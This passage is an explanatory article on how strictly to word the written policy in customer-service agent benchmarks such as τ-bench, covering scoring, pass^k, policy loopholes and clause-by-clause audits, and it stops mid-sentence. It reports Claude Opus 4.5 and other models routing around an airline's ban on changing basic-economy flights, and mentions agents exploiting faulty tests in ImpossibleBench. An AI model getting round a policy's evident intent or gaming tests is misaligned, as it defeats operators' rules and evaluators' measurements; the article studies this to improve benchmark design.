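# How strict to make the written policy in an agent benchmark

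## What the written policy does in an agent benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to look things up and change records, as well as write text. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to agents, counting how many they complete successfully. In some benchmarks, the agent also receives a written policy that it must follow during each task, such as a shop's rules for exchanging goods or an airline's rules for changing tickets. The policy determines much of what counts as a correct response, including whether the agent should grant a refund request or politely refuse it.

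### The parts of a policy-based benchmark

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used example from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The tau stands for "tool-agent-user". The agent plays a service representative for a shop or an airline.

Each task uses a database that neither the agent nor the customer can see directly. The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent reads and changes the data through tools, which are Python functions. Seven of the 15 retail tools write to the database. The policy is a document of a few pages that the agent receives in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts.

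A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer from a script that specifies who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. Each task also has a reference answer (often called the gold answer), which consists of the database changes that a correct run makes and any figures the agent must tell the customer. The agent never sees the script or the reference answer.

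The design works only if the policy and script together allow exactly one possible final database. To achieve this, Yao and colleagues drafted a script, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, tightened the script and ran it again. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with zero or low success. This is slow, but it allows a program to grade the results without a human judge.

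### One request from first message to score

Ana Reyes, an invented customer, has received a blue T-shirt in size M and wants it in size L. Her script contains her name, her zip code, and instructions to ask how much any price difference will be and to put it on her credit card.

Ana asks to exchange a shirt. The retail policy requires the agent to verify her identity first, by email address or by name and zip code, so the agent asks for this information and uses a lookup tool to get her customer number. It then reads the order. The status is "delivered", and the policy allows exchanges only for delivered orders. A second lookup shows that the blue shirt in size L is in stock at $46.25. The old shirt cost $40.00.

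Before it changes anything, the agent has to remind Ana to name every item she wants to exchange, list the details of the exchange and get an explicit yes. It tells her that the $6.25 difference will be charged to her credit card, and she agrees. The agent calls the exchange tool with the order number, the old item, the new item and the card. The tool itself checks that the order exists and has arrived, that the new shirt is available, and that the card belongs to Ana's profile. It then sets the order to "exchange requested" and records the details. Ana wants nothing else, so the simulated user sends its stop signal and the run ends.

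The score is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference answer produces (final-state scoring). The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required figure, here "6.25". Ana's agent meets both conditions, so it scores 1. It would still have passed with different phrasing or a second product lookup. It would have scored 0 if it had charged a gift card or sent a black shirt.

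Yao and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the policy text by deleting the policy from the agent's prompt. The success rate of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the retail domain, but from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain. They explain that the retail rules are close to common sense, while a model could not guess the airline rules, such as baggage allowances that vary with membership and cabin. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo lost just 1.2 points on airline tasks, probably because it could not use those rules even when it had them. A high score under a guessable policy is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows rules.

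### Counting repeated success: pass^k

A shop that handles thousands of exchanges cares whether the agent gets Ana's request right every time. A trial is one complete run of an agent on a task, and trials differ because the language models sample their words anew each time. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks.

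Suppose an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With 3 successes in 4 trials and k = 2, there are C(4, 2) = 6 pairs of trials, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain no failure, so the estimate is 3/6 = 0.5. Squaring the success rate would give 0.5625 instead. That shortcut runs too high on average, by p(1 − p)/n for a true success rate p, whereas the counting formula is unbiased.

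The older measure pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. On the same four trials, pass@2 is 1 because every pair includes a success. Pass@k suits code generation, where a programmer can discard a bad draft, while the other measure suits customer service, where a customer cannot undo a cancelled flight.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in consistency. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each trial. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^8 of 50% and the second about 0.4%. GPT-4o in 2024 showed some of the second pattern. It solved more than 60% of retail tasks on a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

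### The τ-bench family

The 2024 original had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In June 2025, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, so the agent must talk the customer through a repair. A program assembled 2,285 telecom tasks from small verified pieces, and the team kept a balanced sample of 114. Barres dates the next release, τ³-bench, to 18 March 2026. That release added a banking domain and spoken conversation. The banking domain, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), has 97 tasks and 698 documents that the agent must search for the relevant rules. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes the spoken version, which has 278 tasks. According to Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, the release also made a broad set of repairs to the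 older tasks. The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September 2026 and asks coding agents to build the customer-service agent themselves, from a simulated business's records and a client they can question.

### What "strict" covers

Every benchmark in this family needs rules that are neither too loose nor too strict. According to Toloka's *TAU-bench extension*, an undated page from a company that sells such datasets, policies that are too loose let agents pass without meeting the intended requirement, while overly strict ones add needless complexity and more checking work. The page also says that a benchmark that is too difficult can become unstable or impossible to score automatically.

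Toloka gives no measurements, and it sells quality control, so it has some interest in making the work look hard. But Yao and colleagues, who built the original benchmark, had a similar worry. They wrote the simplest policies they could because simple rules were easier to keep consistent and to annotate. They accepted some loss of realism so that they could check the tasks, and they listed more complex policies as a future improvement.

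The trouble with the advice is the word "strict", which covers three separate properties of a policy.

Precision is the extent to which the text determines one correct action for each situation. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench clause by clause and found gaps in both. One retail rule lets the agent call the exchange tool only "once per order", but the policy doesn't specify whether a call that fails because the agent mistyped an item number counts. The airline policy lets a customer cancel within "24 hrs" of booking, but it is unclear whether a booking exactly 24 hours old qualifies.

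Severity is how much the policy forbids. Ana may exchange her shirt for another size but not for a pair of shoes, because the retail policy forbids exchanging an item for a different type of product. A policy that forbade all exchanges would be more severe.

Complexity is how many conditions the policy has and how much they depend on one another. Cao counted 24 conditional clauses in the airline policy and 13 in the retail one. The gap in complexity is larger than these counts suggest, because a retail action mostly depends on a single status, "pending" or "delivered", while an airline cancellation can depend on the time of booking, the cabin, the insurance and the customer's reason. The agent also needs some of those facts again to decide on compensation.

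A policy can be high on one of these and low on another. "No order can be exchanged" is as severe as an exchange rule can be, but it is short and clear. The airline's table of free checked bags is fairly complex, with nine entries, one for each combination of three membership levels and three cabins. Yet it forbids nothing, since extra bags are allowed for $50 each, and it is also clear. For example, a silver member in economy gets two free bags per passenger.

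Adding one sentence can make a policy more precise without forbidding anything new. For example, the once-per-order rule could include the sentence "A call that returns an error does not count." That would make clear what the agent with the mistyped number may do. The sentence also matches the 2024 exchange tool, whose code returns its error before it changes the order.

Other clarifications do remove something the policy arguably allowed. The airline policy allows a goodwill certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", and readers disagree on whether the change or cancellation is required or just what usually happens first. Cao proposes a sentence that makes it a requirement, which raises severity for anyone who had relied on the broader reading. A sentence granting the certificate either way would have been just as precise. The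 writer has to decide both how precise and how severe the policy should be, and "make the policy stricter" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Passes not earned, failures not deserved

Mistakes in these choices affect the scores in two ways. One is that an agent can pass without earning it. If Ana's agent exchanges the shirt without first asking for a yes, it breaks the policy but still scores 1, because the final database is the same as if it had asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a score of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success. Imprecise wording is another source of unearned passes, because an agent may get around a prohibition by steps that the text permits one at a time, such as upgrading a basic-economy ticket in order to change its flights.

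The other form is an undeserved failure. Suppose Ana has two credit cards and her script doesn't specify which one to use. The agent has to pick one, and whether it matches the card in the reference answer is a matter of chance. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, found faults of this kind while adapting τ-bench into Japanese. They judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid, after two years of revisions by others.

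The policy can also cause an unfair score when the script is flawless. Cao uses the term "policy loophole" for a point where the policy is silent, ambiguous or inconsistent, so that an agent could defend more than one action. In one airline task, a customer with three passengers complains of a delay, and the reference answer was to issue a $150 certificate and leave the booking alone. In one trial, GPT-5 read the certificate clause as requiring a change of flights, so it changed the flights and issued a $150 certificate. It scored 0 because the changed flights made the database differ from the reference.

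None of the 12 trials that Cao examined on that task, four each from three models, earned a point. Some failed for ordinary reasons, such as the three trials of one model that ended in repeated tool errors, and another model paid for one passenger instead of three. But in the τ³-bench revision, Sierra's maintainers removed the certificate from the reference answer, reasoning that the customer does not want to change or cancel. That made it correct to withhold the certificate, as GPT-5 had done in its other three trials, even though the policy text had not changed.

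Such faults cause a larger share of failures as agents improve. Yano and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each of the 50 English airline tasks, after correcting an error in how the benchmark added up its scores. It passed 87.3% of all trials, but only 27.8% of those on the six tasks that they went on to repair for the Japanese version. These percentages imply that 13 of the 19 failed trials were on those six tasks, though some of the six faults may be in a script rather than the policy.

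## Writing a rule that secures the intended outcome

Basic economy is an airline's cheapest and most restricted ticket. The airline policy in τ²-bench contains the sentences "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." Each seems clear alone, but together they leave open whether a customer may pay for a better cabin and then change flights under that cabin's rules. Agents and task writers have interpreted the policy both ways.

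### Two routes around the rule

Suppose Ana Reyes, the customer from the retail example, holds a basic economy ticket from Boston to Denver on 20 May and now has to travel on 22 May. The agent would break the rule if it changed her flights directly. It could get her to Denver on 22 May in two other ways that take more steps.

One is to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. In τ²-bench the same tool does both, so the agent first calls it with ordinary economy as the new cabin and Ana's old flight numbers, and Ana pays the difference in fare. Now that she is out of basic economy, the policy permits a change of flights if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same, and they do. The agent calls the tool again with the flights for 22 May. It could move her back to basic economy afterwards.

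Cao explains that the words "without changing the flights" could be a condition (you may change cabin only if you keep your flights) or an observation (a cabin change need not involve a flight change). The first call satisfies both readings because it leaves the flights as they were. The policy permits each step by itself but doesn't specify whether a ticket bought as basic economy still counts as basic economy after the upgrade.

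The other route is to cancel Ana's reservation and sell her a new ticket for 22 May, so the agent never modifies anything. The cancellation rule requires any one of four conditions: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. If Ana booked last night, the agent can cancel. If she booked a month ago without insurance, it seems that it can't. Cao found some doubt here too, because the policy elsewhere describes insurance as a way to get a refund, so a reader could take the four conditions as governing the refund and not the cancellation. GPT-5 took both positions in different trials of the same task.

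Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, found both routes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on the model's tests, describes runs in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as something other than a modification, and others in which it upgraded the customer first. Nobody had told it to look for loopholes, and several versions saved during training did the same. In its written reasoning, the model called one customer's situation after a death in the family "heartbreaking". Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behaviour.

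Opus 4.5 lost points for both routes because the scoring treated refusal as the correct response. Its airline score rose from about 70% to 87.8% after Anthropic fixed the loopholes and other faults in the tasks. Anthropic advised against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

More than one model has tried the upgrade route. Cao studied a task in which a customer with a family emergency wants to move a basic economy flight. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking each tried the upgrade in one of four trials and scored 0 for it. Mistral Large 3 never mentioned the upgrade on that task, though it failed three of its four trials in other ways.

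### The dispute over what the rule is for

Anthropic published two views of the upgrade route. In the system card, it wrote that such routes conflicted with the "apparent intent" of the policies and led to an outcome that the policy "was designed to prevent". In the model's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, it instead called upgrading first an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, which the benchmark marked as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it. It added that in other contexts, clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task as intended.

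An announcement is meant to promote the model, so its praise should carry somewhat less weight. It also mentions only the upgrade route, not cancelling and rebooking. But the disagreement about upgrading is real, because the airline either objects to Ana paying for economy in order to change her flights or it doesn't.

The original benchmark doesn't support a blanket refusal either. Yao and colleagues opened their paper with a customer, Mia Li, who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. She bought her basic economy ticket 21 hours ago. The agent tells her that it can't change the reservation but can cancel it and book a new one, since she is still within 24 hours of booking. Yao and colleagues present this as the solution the agent needs to propose. They evidently didn't intend the ban on modification to keep Mia off a different flight. It only stopped the agent from changing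 her existing reservation, and the cancellation rule determined whether she could switch flights by canceling and rebooking.

The reference answers in τ²-bench are also inconsistent. In the family-emergency task, the correct response is to refuse everything the customer asks for. In another task, Ivan Rossi has three basic economy tickets from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. He doesn't ask for an upgrade, but his script makes him willing to accept one if the agent tells him that his tickets are basic economy. The reference answer upgrades him and then changes his flights. The two clauses give an agent no reason to treat these customers differently. The τ³-bench revision later resolved both tasks by editing the customers' scripts, without changing the clauses.

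Real airlines' policies suggest one possible purpose. According to American Airlines' *Basic Economy* page, customers cannot change these tickets, except that they can change or cancel within 24 hours of purchase if they booked at least two days before departure. NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin*, a consumer guide, says that upgrading to a main cabin fare can sometimes get around a change fee or a partial refund, but makes sense only if the savings exceed the cost of the upgrade.

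On this view, the restriction lets the airline charge more for a flexible seat than for an inflexible one. When Ana upgrades, she pays the economy fare for the economy terms, so the airline loses nothing it meant to protect. It would lose something if she upgraded, changed her flights, and then went back to basic economy for a refund. But an airline could have another purpose, such as knowing early how full each flight will be, and then even the paid upgrade would defeat it. Neither clause gives a purpose, so an agent has to guess.

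In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the model's conduct was fine unless someone had explicitly told it to follow the spirit of the rules, and that if the airline didn't like it, the airline should fix the rule. He added that human representatives had done the same for him. When he put the question to several models, Opus 4.5 leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. The poll was informal, but this disagreement is what one would expect if the intent can't be recovered from the text.

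Mowshowitz's argument is weaker as a general account of good conduct. An employee who knew what the airline wanted and worked around it would be doing wrong even if the manual allowed it. But an agent in a benchmark has no manager to ask and no record of past decisions. "Fix the rule" is the right advice for the benchmark's author, because only the author can decide what the policy allows.

The author has to decide on the intended outcome before choosing any words. Consider two sentences that might follow the existing clauses:

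- "After an upgrade, the rules of the new cabin apply."
- "A ticket bought as basic economy keeps its basic economy limits after an upgrade."

The first version lets Ana travel on 22 May, and the second keeps her on her original flight. The two versions are equally precise, as with the certificate clause.

Either sentence also settles a case the author may not have considered. The policy lets customers cancel business-class flights, and Cao notes that it's unclear whether this includes tickets upgraded to business class. If it does, a basic economy customer could upgrade to business and then cancel. A sentence about which cabin's rules apply covers this case, unlike one that forbids only "upgrading in order to change flights".

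### Three ways to draft the rule

An author can forbid a method, forbid an outcome, or state a purpose and leave the agent to apply it. For Ana's ticket, the three drafts might be:

1. Method: "The agent must not change the flights on a reservation while its cabin is basic economy."
2. Outcome: "A customer who bought basic economy must not end up on different flights, whatever steps the agent takes, including a cabin change or a cancellation and new booking."
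3. Purpose: "Basic economy is cheap because the customer gives up flexibility. Help customers in any way that respects this bargain."

| Ana's request | Method draft | Outcome draft | Purpose draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the flights directly | Refuse | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| Upgrade, pay the difference, then change | Allow | Refuse | The agent decides |
| Upgrade, change, then downgrade for a refund | Allow | Refuse | The agent decides, with good reason to refuse |
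| Cancel within 24 hours of booking, then rebook | Allow | Refuse | The agent decides |

The method draft settles all four requests, blocks almost no legitimate help, and is the easiest to score. A program goes through the agent's tool calls and checks which cabin the reservation was in before each flight change. It can't just look for the tool's name, because the agent uses the same tool to change cabins. However, the draft allows too much if the author wanted Ana to stay on her flight.

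A method rule also makes the form of an action matter, sometimes more than it should. In Ivan Rossi's task, each of the three models that Cao tested sent the new cabin and the new flight in a single call in one trial. All three trials scored 0, although Ivan would have been upgraded and on the nonstop flight with one call or two. The method draft would also forbid the single call, because the cabin is still basic economy when the agent makes the call. An author who doesn't care about the number of calls should add that the agent may combine them.

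The outcome draft gives the opposite answer to the method draft on all four requests except the direct change. It is close to what Anthropic tried with Opus 4.5. When the policy said more explicitly that it was meant to prevent any path to modification, not just direct modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic doesn't report how often the model used them before or after the change, how many runs it made, or whether the model also began to refuse things that the policy allows. The result makes it plausible that an outcome rule can work for at least one model, but it doesn't show how reliably or with what side effects.

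That drawback could be considerable, because the outcome draft blocks a good deal of legitimate help. It would stop the agent from offering Mia Li the solution in Yao and colleagues' example. Read literally, it would also leave a customer stranded if the airline cancelled her flight, because any replacement would be a different flight. The policy's author can write exceptions for both cases, but each one adds a condition to the policy.

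Defining the outcome is also harder than it looks. In one of Cao's tasks, a customer wants to change the destination of a basic economy return flight. In two of four trials, GPT-5 booked a separate reservation and scored 0 both times. Anyone can buy a second ticket, so it's unclear whether that customer "ended up on different flights". The policy's author needs to specify whether a new purchase counts, and whether it matters that the customer keeps the old ticket.

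Once the author has settled this, final-state scoring works well for an outcome rule. The reference answer is a database in which Ana's flights are unchanged and she has no replacement booking. Any route that succeeds, even one nobody foresaw, will produce a database that differs from this reference. The comparison misses an agent that suggests a forbidden route if the customer declines, because the database stays the same.

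Cao's proposed compromise forbids the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. Under this rule, a frequent flyer who knows about the workaround can use it, while Ana, who doesn't, stays on her flight. Some companies may want that, but it makes the right answer depend on what the customer already knows. Two runs can end with the same database, so a scorer has to read the conversation to find out who mentioned the upgrade first. The original Ivan Rossi only said he was willing to upgrade, which is arguably not an explicit request. If it isn't, Cao's rule would have made the reference answer for Rossi's task wrong.

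Because the purpose draft rules out no action in advance, it could handle cases that no author would think to list, but it also determines very few outcomes. A scorer would have to judge whether the agent's view of the bargain was reasonable, or the author would have to accept several final databases as correct.

### What agents do when they have to judge

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, tested how agents use this kind of freedom. They started from Amazon's return policy, which leaves many questions open. For example, it requires most returned products to be in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define the phrase. They used a language model to find such ambiguities and had two human experts check them. They then built 40 return requests, each of which depended on how at least one ambiguity was interpreted, and paired each request with 10 customer personalities,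 giving 400 scenarios. Four models played the service agent: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model. Each conversation ended in one of seven outcomes, such as a full refund, a denial, or a transfer to a human.

All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% they reached four different outcomes. Agreement between pairs was also low. On a subset of 98 scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed 21.1% of the time.

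The models were also inconsistent from one run to the next. Borkakoty and colleagues ran each one three times on the same subset. Two runs of the same model had the same outcome 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. For most of the models, much of the disagreement appears between runs, so it would be misleading to treat each model as having a settled reading of the policy. Some of that disagreement comes from the simulated customer, whose messages also varied.

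Irrelevant instructions also affected the agents' decisions. In all four models, agents with a "direct" personality denied more requests than agents with a "very helpful" one. So under the purpose draft, Ana's chance of travelling on 22 May might depend on a line about tone elsewhere in the prompt.

These figures describe requests that the researchers chose because they were ambiguous. Agents would presumably agree far more often about an ordinary return. Two people who listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially, so the disagreement isn't simply a failing of the models. A benchmark with a single reference answer would still score many defensible runs 0. Borkakoty and colleagues had language models grade each conversation on several scales, including how well the policy supported the agent's decision, rather than giving it a single pass or fail.

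They also tried changing the policy's text, running 80 of the scenarios with the original policy, with an added passage that clarified the ambiguities, and with a hard rule that dictated the resolution. The clarified policy did best on average on every quality they graded, and they report that resolving the ambiguities raised policy adherence by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. They attribute the hard rule's lower scores to a fixed directive forcing the agent into decisions that contradict its own reasoning.

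That is weak support for telling the agent what a rule means instead of only what to do. The grades came from another language model. When pairs of human experts graded a sample of conversations to calibrate it, they gave the same score only 23% of the time, although they were within one point of each other 72% of the time. The experiment also measured decision quality, not whether agents agreed more often, which is what an author with one reference answer most needs to know.

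### Precision moves the work from scoring to writing

Legal theorists have studied the same choice. They call a precise directive, such as a speed limit, a rule, and an open-ended one, such as "drive with reasonable care", a standard. Ana's method and outcome drafts are rules, and her purpose draft is a standard. Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), and Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), both treated the degree of precision as a trade-off. A rule takes more work to write because its author has to think through the cases in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply because someone has to decide what it requires each time.

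This way of counting favours rules in most benchmarks, because the author writes a clause once but agents and scorers apply the policy in every trial. Cao's airline data alone cover 600 runs. If a person had to decide for each run whether the agent had respected the basic economy bargain, the judging would soon take longer than the few hours needed to write a better sentence.

The exception is a benchmark meant to test whether an agent can recognise the purpose of a rule and act on it. If the policy lists every workaround the agent must refuse, a refusal shows only that the agent can follow a list. An author who wants to test judgment has to leave some room for it deliberately and accept that scoring will take more effort. Final-state scoring assumes a definite rule, but the τ²-bench airline tasks used it with two clauses that left a good deal to the agent's judgment.

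### Stating what is allowed as well as what is forbidden

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models and has had to rewrite its own instructions. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) recommends that a task prompt contain "all and only" the rules the evaluators intend to enforce. If a rule is missing, agents can cheat. If a rule is too broad, it prevents legitimate strategies and the test underestimates what the agent can do. If some models exploit unclear rules more than others, the scores partly measure that tendency instead of the intended skill.

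The examples come from cybersecurity, but the drafting problem is the same as Ana's. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a target through a known software vulnerability. CAISI's old prompt limited the agent to the information and files it was given, and told it not to look up further details of the vulnerability online. Read literally, the prompt stopped the agent from downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do and CAISI considered reasonable. The new rule explicitly allows the agent to download and inspect the source code, but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attack code.

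CAISI also added a rule that, unlike the outcome draft, regulates the method. The agent must cause the specified damage by exploiting the vulnerability described in the task. If it succeeds another way, such as by flooding the server with traffic, the attempt counts as a failure. The outcome alone isn't enough because the benchmark is supposed to measure a particular skill. Whether to regulate the method or the outcome depends on what the author wants to find out. An airline that cares only about which flight Ana takes has no reason to regulate the method.

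CAISI reports that rewriting its prompts reduced false alarms from the software it uses to search transcripts for cheating. It gives no figures and doesn't report whether agents behaved differently. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave coding agents programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting faulty tests, and found that stricter instructions could reduce this exploitation.

Applied to basic economy, "all and only" means that the policy should contain the permissions next to the prohibition. Suppose the author wants the result in Yao and colleagues' example, where Mia Li can cancel and rebook, and also the refusal in the family-emergency task. This version would secure both:

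"The agent must not change the flights on a ticket bought as basic economy, even after a cabin change. The agent may cancel such a ticket if it meets one of the four cancellation conditions, and may then sell the customer any new ticket."

This policy settles all four of Ana's requests. The agent refuses the direct change and both versions of the upgrade, but lets her cancel and rebook within 24 hours. If the airline has cancelled a customer's flight, the customer can get a new one. A program can score compliance from the final database if the database records the cabin the customer first booked. The policy would make the reference answer for Ivan Rossi's task wrong, so an author who prefers that answer should instead write that a cabin change lifts the limit, and say whether the customer may move back to basic economy afterwards.

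## Auditing the policy text before writing tasks

The rewritten basic economy rule settles Ana's four requests, but an author can't think of every request in advance, so it helps to search the policy text for places where it leaves the answer open. The best time to do this is before anyone writes tasks, because each reference answer depends on one reading of the policy, and someone has to recheck every answer if the wording changes later.

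Cao proposes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reads only the policy, clause by clause, and then examines failed runs to see whether the policy's wording caused any of them.

### Four tests for each clause

Splitting the policy into single requirements is a useful first step, since one sentence can contain several. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a checker for agents' actions, did this by hand for the τ²-bench airline policy and extracted 43 requirements from 167 lines.

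The auditor then applies four tests to each clause. Suppose Ana has an economy ticket and wants to move up to business class. The policy lets her change cabin and requires her to pay any difference in price. Each test raises a question:

1. **Scope:** Does the policy cover the situation? As before, it's unclear whether an upgraded ticket counts as a business flight that Ana may cancel.
2. **Boundary:** Does the clause deal with edge cases? If business class happens to cost exactly what Ana paid, she may or may not have to name a payment method.
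3. **Composition:** Do the clauses work together? Business passengers get more free bags, but the policy doesn't specify whether an upgrade gives Ana the larger allowance.
4. **Assumption:** Does the clause depend on something that nobody wrote down? The policy takes for granted that Ana will pay the difference. It has no instruction for an agent whose customer hears the price and refuses.

A clause that fails any of the tests is a candidate loophole. Cao sorts the candidates into five categories. The last column is a tally of the entries in the catalogue.

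| Category | What is wrong | Example | Loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy doesn't address the situation at all | Customers can't book a delayed flight, but can they cancel one? | 4 |
| Silent on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but omits a boundary condition | Does a customer get compensation per passenger once for the reservation, or once for each cancelled flight? | 6 |
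| Conflicting clauses | Two rules, each clear alone, give contradictory answers | Does the "health or weather" limit on insurance decide who may cancel, or only who gets a refund? | 0, with 1 excluded |
| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on a concept that the policy never defines | Agents transfer requests that they cannot handle. Does that include requests the policy forbids? | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | The policy doesn't specify whether an agent can apply clear rules in sequence | A shopper changes the items in a pending order. Can she return them after delivery? | 3 |

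The categories overlap. Cao classifies the question of Ana refusing the price under implicit preconditions, but elsewhere lists a customer declining an offer as an edge case. This does little harm, because identifying the open question matters more than labeling it. For each finding, an auditor should record the clause's exact wording, a situation it doesn't settle, and at least two defensible answers.

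Cao found 17 loopholes this way, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy, all before looking at any agent's run. The second stage confirmed five on seven airline tasks. Two of those five concern the same sentence about compensation and affect the same tasks, so four might be a fairer count. Most of the other 12 had no effect because no existing task depended on them, and the retail tools happened to block both retail loopholes.

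Failed runs therefore revealed no loophole that reading the text had missed, which is encouraging for an author who has no runs yet. But some of the airline loopholes were already well known. Anthropic had published the upgrade route and the cancel-and-rebook route in November 2025, so finding them in the text in 2026 is not a strong test of the method. A better test would be to audit a new policy, set the list of loopholes aside, and later count how many of the disputed tasks involve a loophole on the list.

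### Checking failed runs against the text

For the second stage, the auditor puts everything about a task into one document: its description, the customer's script, the relevant database records, the reference answer and the policy. When an agent fails the task, the auditor asks three questions:

- Did the agent rely on a particular clause?
- Is that clause really ambiguous or silent on the point?
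- Could a competent human representative have defended the same decision?

Cao counts a task as affected by a loophole only if the answer to all three questions is yes. A failure doesn't count if the simulated user departed from its script, or if the agent made a clear mistake unrelated to the ambiguity. The third question keeps the audit from excusing every agent that can quote a clause in its favour, but it is the most subjective.

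### The certificate for a delayed flight

The compensation clause in the airline policy is a good test of the procedure because both stages flagged it. A customer is eligible for compensation if she is a silver or gold member, has travel insurance, or flies business, but agents may not offer it unless she asks. If she complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation", the agent can offer $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation".

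On a strict reading, the customer must change or cancel her booking to get the certificate. On a lenient reading, those words only describe what usually happens when a flight is late, and she can get the certificate without doing either.

In Task 2, Noah Muller complains about a delayed flight on a trip from Boston to Las Vegas. He is travelling alone, and his gold membership and insurance each make him eligible. The reference answer gives him $50 and leaves his booking unchanged, which fits the lenient reading.

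GPT-5 took the strict reading in all four trials and scored 0 each time. In one, it told Noah that it could issue a certificate only if the delay led to a change or cancellation. Mistral Large 3 issued a certificate in two trials. The first was for $50 and passed. The second was for $200 because the model used the rate for cancelled flights and counted the passengers on the wrong reservation. Kimi K2 Thinking never reached the question of compensation, since three of its runs ended in repeated tool errors and the fourth in missing data.

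Cao describes the ten runs without a certificate as consistent with the strict reading. But four of those ten are Kimi's broken runs, which can't be evidence for any reading. The agent withheld the certificate in six of the eight informative runs.

In Task 5, Mei Brown, a regular member, complains about a delay to a business-class booking for four passengers. The reference answer is to look up her profile and offer nothing. Cao points out that the answer seems to be based only on her membership, although flying business makes her eligible for compensation. The answer is still correct on the strict reading, because she doesn't ask to change or cancel anything.

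GPT-5 passed all four trials of this task. Kimi passed three and failed the fourth, in which it changed Mei's flights and then issued a $200 certificate. Mistral passed two and failed the other two because it accepted her false claim to be a gold member.

Only Kimi's failure clearly depends on the clause. Mistral could have checked Mei's membership, so its failures look like the plain mistakes that the second stage is supposed to exclude. If so, one run in 12 supports the claim that a loophole affected Task 5.

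The two tasks are more revealing together, assuming that both customers ask for compensation:

| Task | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Noah Muller | No certificate | $50 | $50 |
| 5, Mei Brown | No certificate | $200 | No certificate |

Neither reading makes both reference answers correct. If a benchmark already has tasks, an auditor can repeat this check for every flagged clause without running any agents, by listing the tasks that depend on the clause and seeing whether one reading fits them all.

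The word "can" in the policy doesn't justify both answers. If the agent is free to refuse Mei because it only "can" offer a certificate, it is also free to refuse Noah, and $50 is no longer the only correct result in Task 2. None of Cao's 17 entries covers "can", so the catalogue is probably incomplete.

On the wording alone, the strict reading is better. The delay clause mentions changing or cancelling, while the neighbouring clause on cancelled flights offers $100 per passenger once the agent has confirmed the facts and doesn't mention either. There was no reason to add those words to the delay clause if they made no difference.

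But the strict reading has an odd result for Noah, who couldn't qualify even if he wanted to change or cancel. One of his flights has already landed, so the policy doesn't let the agent cancel the booking or change its cabin. He is also in basic economy, and the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. He could qualify only if something as minor as adding a suitcase counts as changing the reservation.

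The clause also remained after at least one rewrite. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about customers' emotions, reprints an older version in which the eligibility conditions are part of the same sentence. The τ²-bench version moves those conditions elsewhere but keeps the phrase about changing or cancelling, so a policy still needs testing after it has been tidied.

Cao's proposed sentence adopts the strict reading. It makes compensation depend on the customer agreeing to a change or cancellation and the agent completing it, and it denies compensation to a customer who declines. This settles Tasks 2 and 5, but it refers to compensation in general. Read literally, it would also take the $100 certificate away from customers whose flights the airline cancelled, unless they changed or cancelled their bookings too. It doesn't settle the question of the suitcase either. A narrower version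 would be:

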